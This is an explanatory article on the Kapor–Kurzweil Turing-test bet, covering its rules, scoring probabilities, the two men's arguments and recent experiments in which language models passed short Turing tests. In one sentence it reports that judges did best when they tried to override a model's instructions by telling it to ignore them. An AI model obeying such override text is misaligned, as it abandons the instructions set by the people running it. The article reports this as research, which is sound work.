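# The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test

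## What did Kapor and Kurzweil bet on, and what counts as a pass?

In 2002 Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor bet that no machine would pass, and Kurzweil bet that one would. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with hidden humans and a machine and try to tell which is which. The money goes to charity. The bet was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of long-term predictions and charity wagers.

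Kapor founded Lotus Development, the company behind the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, and by 2002 he was investing in start-ups. Kurzweil is an inventor and author. In a podcast interview with him, Leo Laporte credited him with the first flatbed scanner, the first optical character recognition system and a machine that reads print aloud to blind people (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025). Since 1999, Kurzweil has forecast that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

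### Turing's test and its missing details

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. The first version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) has three human players. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the machine competes against a human who is trying to help the interrogator identify it. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, calls this human the "foil", and the rules of the bet use the same word.

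Turing left most of the practical details open. He mentioned a length of time and a type of interrogator only in a forecast that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. He was predicting how far the technology would get by 2000, but people often treat those numbers as the pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that he also didn't specify a number of trials.

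In a 1952 BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury. The jury judges many times, and sometimes the hidden party is a man. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot adds, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, that Turing let the jury ask anything and let the machine use tricks. He thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

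Turing's words support both an easy test (five minutes with an average person) and a very hard one, so two people who bet on "the Turing test" without further terms could both claim to have won.

### The wording and the stakes

Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) states, "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor is the predictor and Kurzweil the challenger. Under the detailed terms, Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, although "by 2029" alone could mean before that year begins.

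Kapor and Kurzweil each put in $10,000, as Harmon (2002) reports in the newspaper article *Wanna Bet?*. The register gives the total, $20,000, while Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) give each man's share in the Wired article that presented the first long bets, also titled *Wanna Bet?*. It was then the biggest of the 11 bets on the site. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

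### The rules

Kurzweil prepared the detailed terms in consultation with Kapor, and they appeared on Kurzweil's website on 9 April 2002 as *A Wager on the Turing Test*. The terms begin with two definitions.

The rules define a Human as a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether a brain implant or an external computer. They also rule out genetic engineering beyond the human level of 2001. The definition applies to everyone who judges, organizes or competes as a human. Read literally, the ban on external computers might exclude anyone who owns a phone. The sensible reading is that nobody may use a machine for help during the test, which matters more now that a judge could ask a chatbot to assess a suspicious answer.

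The bet defines a Computer as any nonbiological intelligence, including its hardware and software. A Computer may emulate biological neurons but may not contain them or a biological human, which rules out a hidden operator who types the hard answers. The definition does not limit the machine's size or cost.

A committee of three turns these general terms into a detailed procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or name a designee, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable and has no designee, the foundation must look for the person who best represents the views that bettor set out in his essay for the bet. The committee specifies the equipment, the instructions to all participants and the checks against cheating, which the rules make its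 main concern. It must follow Turing's 1950 paper on anything the general rules do not cover.

An official session has at least three trials, each a full round of interviews and voting. Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the foundation may call a session before 2029. Whoever calls it selects or provides the one computer that competes and, unless it is the foundation, must also pay for the session or raise the money. The foundation may refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029 if more would be too great a burden.

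For each trial, the committee appoints three judges and three foils, and the judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and at least 72 hours for a session of three or more trials. The machine has to imitate a human for at least 18 of those hours.

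The machine and the human foils all try to respond in as human a way as possible, and all of them may invent a life history. The machine could hardly pass otherwise, since an honest answer about its childhood would give it away. The permission is odder for the foils. Turing thought the human player's best strategy was probably to tell the truth, because her aim was to help the interrogator, whereas a foil in the bet aims to come across as human. In practice the two aims will mostly coincide, but a foil who invents an elaborate past and then contradicts it improves the machine's chances of passing.

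### The two conditions for a pass

After the interviews, each judge votes "human" or "machine" on every candidate. The machine passes the human determination test if at least two of the three judges call it human.

Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). A candidate's median rank is the middle of its three ranks. The machine passes the rank order test if its median rank is at least equal to those of two of the three foils. It must meet both conditions to pass overall.

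Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The machine's median rank of 3 is higher than those of foils B and C, so it passes the rank order test. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, all three judges mistake a person for the machine and call the real machine human, so the machine passes both tests.

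Now suppose that two judges again call the machine human, but the ranks are these:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the three judges took the machine for a person, so it passes the human determination test. But its median rank of 2 beats only foil C, so it fails the rank order test and therefore the trial. Both examples also show how much the result depends on the weakest foil. If the committee recruits a person who chats woodenly, the machine has one fewer serious rival.

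### How a perfect imitation would do

Imagine a machine whose conversation gives the judges no clue at all. They can only guess. Assume that each judge must name exactly one of the four candidates as the machine, picks at random and does not confer with the others. Each judge then calls the real machine human with probability 3/4. The chance that at least two of the three do so is

3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 27/64 + 27/64 = 27/32,

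or about 84 percent.

If each judge in the rank order test ranks the four candidates at random, with every order equally likely and no ties, the machine passes at least half the time. It is as likely to be in the top two by median rank as in the bottom two, and a place in the top two is a pass. Equal medians can only help it, because the rule accepts a median that is "equal to or greater". Counting all 13,824 combinations of three rankings gives an exact chance of 9/16, or about 56 percent.

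These two probabilities should not simply be multiplied, because a judge's vote and ranking will normally agree. If every judge names the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, any machine that passes the rank order test also passes the human determination test. A candidate has a median rank of 1 only if at least two of the three judges rank it last, so only one candidate can have that median. A machine with a median of 1 is therefore below all three foils and fails the rank order test. A machine that passes must have a median of at least 2, which means at least two judges did not rank it last and so called it human.

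On these assumptions, a flawless imitation passes a trial 9 times in 16. The other 7 results are failures caused by the scoring, not by any weakness in the machine. To do reliably better, a machine has to seem more human than the people it competes with.

### What the rules leave open

The most consequential gap in the rules is that they contain no formula for combining the results of a session's trials, of which there are at least three. With three independent trials, the perfect machine passes the session about 92 percent of the time if one pass is enough, 59 percent if it needs two, and 18 percent if it needs all three. The final sentence of the rules, which gives Kurzweil the win if a computer passes "as described above", could be read as requiring only one successful trial, since the two conditions refer to a single set of interviews and votes. But then it is hard to see why the bettors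 wanted three. A majority seems the natural compromise, but the committee will have to choose.

The committee will also have to decide how expert the judges should be. The rules leave this to its "best judgment". Kapor's essay for the bet describes a smart judge bent on exposing the machine, and Kurzweil's assumes a competent one, but neither description is in the rules. The committee could appoint a member of the public who enjoys two hours of pleasant chat or a researcher who knows the typical failures of current models, and the two would run very different tests. The rules also leave unclear whether the same judges and foils serve in all three trials. Returning judges would have had practice and might recognize the machine's style from the previous round.

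The bet also has no rule on whether the judges know that exactly one candidate is a machine. In Turing's 1950 game, the interrogator knows that one of the two candidates is a machine. The 27/32 calculation also assumes this knowledge, because each judge names one machine. But under the bet, judges give a separate verdict on each candidate, so a judge without that information could call all four human, or three of them machines. If judges toss a coin for each candidate, the perfect machine's chance of passing the human determination test drops from 27/32 to 1/2. If they tend to believe candidates are human, its chance rises toward 1. The rank order test is less affected, because judges compare the candidates with one another however many machines they think there are.

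Whoever calls a session before the final one in 2029 supplies the machine. The rules presuppose that the final session will happen, but nobody has a duty to call it or find a computer for it. Whoever calls it is exempt from paying for it, but no one else is required to pay. Kurzweil has an obvious motive to bring the best machine available. As written, though, the rules allow another committee member to call a session and choose a poor one. Before 2029 that would do little harm, because a failed session does not end the bet, though it might use up one of the two sessions that the foundation has to hold. In the last weeks of 2029 it could decide the outcome.

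### Changing the rules and ending the bet

Kapor and Kurzweil can amend the general rules by agreement, or the committee can if either man is unavailable. An amendment is allowed only if the rules prove inconsistent, conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine, are unfair, or are not feasible to carry out. Turing's intent is probably the broadest of these grounds. Someone could use it to argue for tougher judges if a machine seemed to be passing on charm alone, or for a looser ranking rule because a perfect imitation should not fail so often. While both men are available, either can veto a change. If the committee takes over, its middle member may hold the deciding vote, although the committee also sets its own procedure for breaking deadlocks.

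Most of the gaps can be filled without amending the rules, because the committee already has the power to settle "any other details needed". That plausibly covers the number of passes required and what the judges know. The rules seem not to have changed, since Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), which he reposted in July 2020, has the same ones.

Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes the test in an official session before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, and on a literal reading of the terms, he wins even if nobody ever organized a session.

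Declaring the winner is a separate step that follows the register's general rules, the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, that settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. The bettors can agree without a session, so Kapor could concede based on evidence from elsewhere, or Kurzweil could accept that time had run out. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), the foundation adjudicates after the end date and then pays the winner's charity. The bet cannot end in a draw or a partial win.

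Passing some other Turing test does not by itself settle the bet. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, made headlines for supposedly passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) noted that the chatbot had not taken the test in the bet, and Kurzweil himself found the program lacking.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly announced a committee or an official session. Kurzweil discussed the bet in his 2025 interview with TWiT without mentioning either. He said the Turing test is "not very well defined", and he kept to 2029 as the year by which everyone would believe a machine had passed.

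## Why did each man expect to win, and how have his reasons held up?

Kapor and Kurzweil each published an essay on the bet in April 2002, and Kurzweil added a reply to Kapor's. Kapor thought that a machine without a human life could not talk convincingly about one. Kurzweil thought that engineers would work out how the brain operates and build machines on the same principles before the end of 2029. Neither man described language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

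### Kapor's case

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, begins with the point that a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything in human experience. He grants that a computer might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show Jeopardy, because both depend on remembering facts. But conversation also calls for imagination, and he doubts that a machine could combine ideas in new ways as well as people do. He suspects that some computer scientists overestimate machines because they underestimate people.

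Kapor's main argument is that a computer can't have human experiences because it has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness. He argues that what people see, smell and touch shapes their memories and their sense of who they are. In his view, emotion is at least as basic as thought and limits what a person can think. People are also conscious and can reflect on themselves. They talk about such experiences all the time, so a smart judge only has to ask about them to expose the machine.

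The best part of Kapor's essay is his argument that a machine could not learn enough about bodies and feelings secondhand. People learn mostly by living, he argues, and much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they know it without being able to put it into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. If people have never written down most of what they know about bodies and feelings, a machine that scans a library will not find it there. Even if the machine had an extraordinary number of facts, the judge would identify it by the gaps in what it could learn.

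Kapor also points to AI's record. In the 1950s, programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems led researchers to expect much more than they got. In the 1980s, investors put a lot of money into expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. These programs were unreliable outside narrow subjects, and many of the companies that made them failed.

Finally, Kapor doubts that anyone can build a mind by copying the brain's information processing. Hormones regulate emotion and emotion regulates thought, and in 2002 scientists knew very little about how these systems interact. He expects scientists to stop comparing the brain to a computer, as they stopped comparing it to a telephone switchboard. His other example, the comparison of the heart to a pump, rather weakens his case, because the heart is a pump and surgeons can replace it with a mechanical one.

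### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil's opening essay combines a forecast about hardware with a plan for the software. He estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying its neurons by the connections per neuron and the operations per second at each connection:

100 billion × 1,000 × 200 = 20 million billion operations per second.

The computing power a dollar buys had grown exponentially for decades, and Kurzweil expected this growth to make this capacity affordable by the bet's deadline.

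Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which meant scanning it in ever finer detail, modeling each region and building machines that use the same methods. He developed this argument in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, where he repeated the 2029 forecast. He thought the software mattered even more than the hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected the software to be ready in time because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year.

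Kurzweil argues from the small size of the genome that the brain is not too complicated to copy. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes about 750 million bytes before compression. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections, so the genome must contain something more like rules for growing a brain, which then organizes itself as it learns. Engineers would need to find those rules, but not the full wiring diagram. This is a good argument that the design is compact, but a compact design can still be very hard to discover, and the genome only works with the help of a living cell.

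Kurzweil argued that once a machine had a basic command of language, it could read all of human literature. Kapor challenged this step with his point about tacit knowledge.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answers the objection about embodiment by saying that machines will have bodies too, in physical or virtual reality. He agrees that emotion is as basic as thought, and he makes emotional intelligence the main target of reverse engineering because he considers it the most complex thing people do. On consciousness, he sets aside whether a machine has inner experience, since the Turing test measures only performance. The machine does need to model itself and its relations with others, but he sees no reason why it couldn't.

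Kurzweil also agrees with Kapor about expert systems. He says the core strength of human intelligence is recognizing patterns, so the machines he has in mind would organize themselves and work in parallel, as the brain does. He isn't worried about hormones, because the system that controls them is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. Kapor had asked whether thought is "all about the bits and just the bits". Kurzweil replies that the brain also uses analog methods, which machines can use too, and he suspects Kapor of believing in some extra ingredient that no machine could have. That seems a little unfair, since Kapor had said only that nobody knew whether information processing was enough.

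Kapor argues that most experience is not book learning. Kurzweil accepts this and calls it Kapor's "most compelling" argument. He answers that machines with bodies will learn by dealing with people directly and by watching huge numbers of human interactions over the web.

Kurzweil also argues that a machine has no human past, so it has to use the permission to invent one, and a fictional life is harder to defend than a real one. He concludes that a machine must surpass human intelligence to pass as human. That conclusion is too broad, because the machine has to be better than most people at keeping a false story straight for two hours, but could still be worse than them at other things.

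Kurzweil's last argument is that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so the next thirty years will bring as much change as 140 years at the 2002 rate. This figure is correct if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end: 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 140. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is closer to 100.

### Where they agreed and where they parted

Both men believed that no machine could pass a well-designed Turing test by using tricks. Kurzweil said a machine would need full human-level intelligence to pass, while Kapor said it would need human experience. Each therefore treated the test as a fair measure of what he cared about.

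Other people now dispute the premise that passing the test requires intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed and show signs of thinking, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who think they have not passed. Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that success on the Turing test is evidence of general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that a system can do well on a benchmark with only an approximation of intelligence. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he also says that fooling people for a few minutes was never a measure of intelligence. Kapor and Kurzweil would probably agree about a few minutes, since their test gives each judge two hours per candidate. But if a machine can pass even a long test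 without intelligence, it could win the bet for Kurzweil without having the intelligence he predicted.

Kapor and Kurzweil's disagreement comes down to whether text carries enough of human experience for a machine to imitate it, and whether that machine has to work like a brain. Kurzweil thought it had to work like a brain. Kapor doubted that a brain-like machine would succeed, but he proposed no easier route, and much of his pessimism depends on there not being one.

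### Learning from text

Kapor was largely wrong in predicting that machines would fail to acquire knowledge from scanned books. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, adjusting the models' internal numbers to reduce errors. These models can discuss grief, hangovers and sore feet fluently without having experienced any of them.

Kapor's mistake was probably to consider only what a single author can put into words. No one has fully described carrying a cup of coffee that is too hot, but millions of people have complained about it, joked about it or warned someone to be careful, and a model can learn the patterns in what they wrote. The test also helps the machine because the judges see only text, so a human foil's tacit knowledge helps her only when it changes what she types.

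Kapor's argument holds up best for questions that anyone with a body can answer easily but whose answers may never have appeared in print. For example, a judge could ask the candidates to press their tongues against their lower teeth, say "lemon" aloud and describe what comes out. A human can simply try it, whereas a language model has to work out the answer from what it has learned about mouths. Experiments with judges would be needed to find out whether enough such questions exist to expose a good model over two hours.

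Developers also trained models on more than text. In his 2025 interview with TWiT, Kurzweil compared language with games such as Go. A program that plays Go can learn from whether it wins, but a conversation has no score, so developers also train models on people's judgments of their answers. This is a limited form of the learning from human contact that Kurzweil had promised in 2002. It is still far from the embodied machines he described in his reply, but models became fluent in conversation without bodies, so he could have contested Kapor's point about embodiment instead of conceding it.

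Kapor's argument from emotion and consciousness assumes that machines feel nothing and that a machine without feelings can't talk as if it had them. He may still be right about the first claim. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says flatly that AI systems are not conscious, while the philosopher Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind sees growing evidence that they might be. Language models have made the second claim much harder to believe.

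### Brain scans and computing power

Kurzweil's forecast about hardware has held up better than any other argument in the exchange. In 2025 he told TWiT that Nvidia's latest chip did half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. At that price, his 20 million billion operations per second cost about $40,000. In his 2005 book, according to AI Impacts, he expected $1,000 to buy 100 million billion per second by the early 2030s. That is 200 times what $1,000 bought by his 2025 figure, or between seven and eight more doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate he assumed in 2002, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2032 or 2033.

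The comparison is rough, because a chip's calculation and a neuron's signal are different things and a computer costs more than its chip. This hardly matters for the bet, since the rules set no limit on the machine's cost.

Kurzweil's plan for the software did much worse, because language models did not come from brain scans. They do use artificial neural networks, whose units loosely imitate neurons, so he was right that machines that learn patterns would overtake machines that follow rules. But even experts in neural networks did not foresee where the method would lead. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls interviewing Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known advocates of neural networks, in 1983. Wright thinks that the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and that nobody fully grasped it until much later.

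Kurzweil also had no firm reason to expect the software to arrive alongside the hardware because, as AI Impacts points out, he never measured progress on the software in years. Critics such as the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially. If a machine passes in 2029, it will have met Kurzweil's date, but not by the method he expected. Kapor had good reason to doubt that method, but he was wrong to think the outcome depended on it.

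Kapor was right that AI's early promises had failed, and his skepticism was ordinary at the time. Kurzweil told TWiT that several hundred experts met at Stanford in about 2000 to examine his forecast, and that the consensus was that passing the test would take 100 years. But the failure of expert systems was weak evidence about machines that learn in a completely different way.

### Can a machine have imagination?

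Kapor doubted that computers could combine ideas in new ways well enough to match people, though he did not say they could never be creative. That doubt faced a severe test in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. If so, it is hard to credit the ideas to a human guiding the machine.

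One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. At first she found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of representing data so that a few spot checks can detect errors. Earlier attempts had stalled using two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code. After weeks of study, Moshkovitz described the new construction as "Hadamard with a noise test" in a lecture abstract included in Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. Adapting a familiar tool to overcome an old obstacle is a good example of what Kapor doubted machines could do.

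In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports two more cases from November. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently with addition and multiplication. The proofs combine a new kind of compression with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. They don't use the elaborate research program mathematicians had built to attack a closely related question. On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the links of least total weight that connect a network. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own work was to check, simplify and clarify them.

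So far, the most famous result reveals less about imagination. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, but the computer-checkable proof is 17.4 million lines long. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas and explain them in their own terms.

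These results refute the claim that machines can only recall and recombine facts in routine ways. They do not meet Kapor's full standard, which was to match everything people can do. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for getting one right, but no program can verify that a joke is funny or that a childhood memory rings true. Brilliance at mathematics can also reveal that a contestant is a machine. Moshkovitz compared the system that wrote the Unique Games proof to aliens. That system was not trying to seem human, but a machine that struck a judge of the bet the same way would lose.

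### What they have said since

If anything, Kapor grew more confident in the years after the essays. Kevin Kelly, who founded Long Bets with Stewart Brand, wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008) that Kapor had recently offered to double, triple or quadruple the bet, with Kurzweil or anyone else who expected AI by 2029. Kapor does not appear to have commented publicly on the bet since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is unclear whether he would still make that offer.

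Kurzweil has not changed his date of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* noted that by 2014 he expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. In June 2024 he emailed Marcus to correct an impression that he had weakened his forecast of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Marcus (2024) quotes him defining AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can, and saying that he still expects it by 2029. He said that matching the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer.

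A year later Kurzweil described AGI to TWiT as the ability to do what an expert can do in every field at once, which is much more than an educated person can do. He still gave the same year, and he called AGI and the Turing test "actually the same prediction". The two may arrive together, but passing the test requires a machine to seem human, and Kurzweil said in the interview that a machine with every human skill would have to "dumb itself down" to avoid giving itself away. A language model took 40 seconds to compare two books, a job that had taken a friend of his four days and that no human foil could do as quickly.

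He also told TWiT that the period of disputed passes, which he expected to last about five years, had begun. He said machines could not yet keep up a fully consistent personality but were getting there. He had raised a similar difficulty in 2002, warning that an invented life is hard to defend. In November 2026, without mentioning the bet, he told Fortune that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done".

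## Have language models come close to passing the test in the bet?

In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33 percent of its judges that it was human after five-minute chats. The organizers said it had passed the Turing test because this beat the 30 percent implied by Turing's forecast for 2000. Kurzweil did not claim victory. He tried the program himself, called it typical of the chatbots of the day and said he had seen better. He also pointed to the rules of the bet, under which fooling one judge in three is not enough.

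Because the chatbot Eugene Goostman was presented as a Ukrainian boy, judges could excuse its bad English and ignorance. Language models also do much better when told to play a character, but they can keep up a conversation. They have passed five-minute and 15-minute tests. Nobody appears to have published a test with two-hour interviews like those in the bet.

### The five-minute and 15-minute tests

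The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the best-known experiments, described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Each judge exchanged text messages with a machine and a human at the same time, on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the human.

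The first group of players was 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, and the second was 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competing with the machine. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, and the median game was only eight messages long.

In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular human character, in this case an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. In other games, the models had a plainer prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them the game's instructions and some recent news.

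The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. If they had only guessed, every figure would be about 50 percent.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
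| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt for human more often than they did the real people. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, a commenter on the question *AGI When?* pointed out that the judges would have done better by guessing at random.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the study, offers the explanation that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. This matters for the bet because the rank order test requires the machine to seem at least as human as two of the three human foils.

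The journal version also adds an experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific participants. The experiment used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired by then. GPT-5 and LLaMa had the same persona prompt, and judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games and LLaMa in 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for ELIZA.

In the five-minute games, questions about the weather and human experience were among the least effective. This counts against Kapor's view that a smart judge could expose a machine by asking about human experience. Jones and Bergen suggest that models' training data contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind that models can easily imitate such answers. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. But few judges tried this, and those who did may have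 been better judges anyway.

### Why the percentages don't carry over

The bet's test differs from these experiments in almost every detail:

| | The short tests | The bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | 5 or 15 minutes with both players at once | Two hours with each candidate |
| Humans competing | One | Three |
| Judges | Students or paid online participants | Three people the committee chooses |
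| Decision | Which of the two is human | "Human" or "machine" for each of four, plus a ranking |
| Result | Share of wins over many games | Pass or fail in each trial |

GPT-4.5's 73 percent is how often judges preferred it to one other player, which differs from how often a judge in the bet would call it human. If the two rates were the same and the judges were independent, it would have about an 82 percent chance of being called human by at least two of three judges, as the bet requires. But a judge who has to pick one player must do so even when both sound like machines, which helps a weak machine. In the bet, that judge could call both machines. A judge who thinks both sound human could also call both human, which helps a good machine.

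The ranking depends on who the foils are. In the experiments, the human foils were whoever signed up, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether those participants would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The committee could look for foils who are lively in conversation and will take the job seriously for six hours.

The judges matter at least as much. With nearly the same prompt, LLaMa won 45 percent of its games with student judges and 65 percent with judges recruited on Prolific. The students may have done better because they could ask about campus life and the latest slang. In both groups, judges who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than the rest. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, pay for correct answers or let judges practice with feedback, and they suggest that future tests try all three.

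### Do longer conversations expose machines?

An interview in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet lasts two hours, eight times as long as the longest of these games. The median conversation in the 15-minute games had 22 messages, so a two-hour interview at the same pace would have about 176. The judge would also follow only one conversation at a time.

The comparison between five-minute and 15-minute games slightly supports Kapor's side of the bet. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's share of wins fell from 65 percent in the shorter games to 56 percent in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 percent. With so few games, either drop could be due to chance. Within the 15-minute experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

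A much larger drop appears in an experiment with older models. In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) had GPT-4 imitate a particular person based on that person's old chat messages. Judges then read pairs of conversations and tried to pick out the one with the machine. They failed 52 percent of the time after three exchanges, 39 percent after ten and 13 percent after 110.

In the longest version, the judges read only the last ten exchanges, the same number as in the ten-exchange version. But GPT-4's writing had changed, and its messages had grown longer compared with those of the person it was imitating. GPT-4 had written both sides of the first 100 exchanges, however, and a real partner might have prevented this change. The result shows that a model's character can drift, but it is weak evidence about models released two years later.

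The test closest in length to the one in the bet took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had probably been trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. But it passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided.

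These games were long mainly because everyone had to question one player while answering another. The average judge asked only about five questions, far fewer than a judge in the bet could ask. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better.

Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers that supports Kapor. The model's answers had the right facts and slang but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Questions about an experience may work when the judge has had it and knows which details an outsider would miss. A committee for the bet could therefore choose judges and foils with something in common, although they must not know each other.

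Other recent studies have not found that judges consistently do better with longer conversations. For *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit discussions alongside imitations written by language models. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge overall. Accuracy was highest at eight comments and close to chance at 16, possibly because readers lost focus. However, these readers couldn't ask questions, while a judge in the bet can ask about a candidate's sister in the first ten minutes and again an hour later.

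Judges may also not use all their time. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people had 20 minutes to tell a particular person from an impersonator, but they consistently decided within ten. Two-hour interviews will help most if the committee finds judges who plan their questions and keep an open mind.

### Why judges can't use software

The bet bars judges from using machine intelligence, and this rule now helps Kurzweil a great deal. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for human judges. When the machine had a persona prompt, the human judges' accuracy fell to 40 percent, while GPTZero's stayed about the same.

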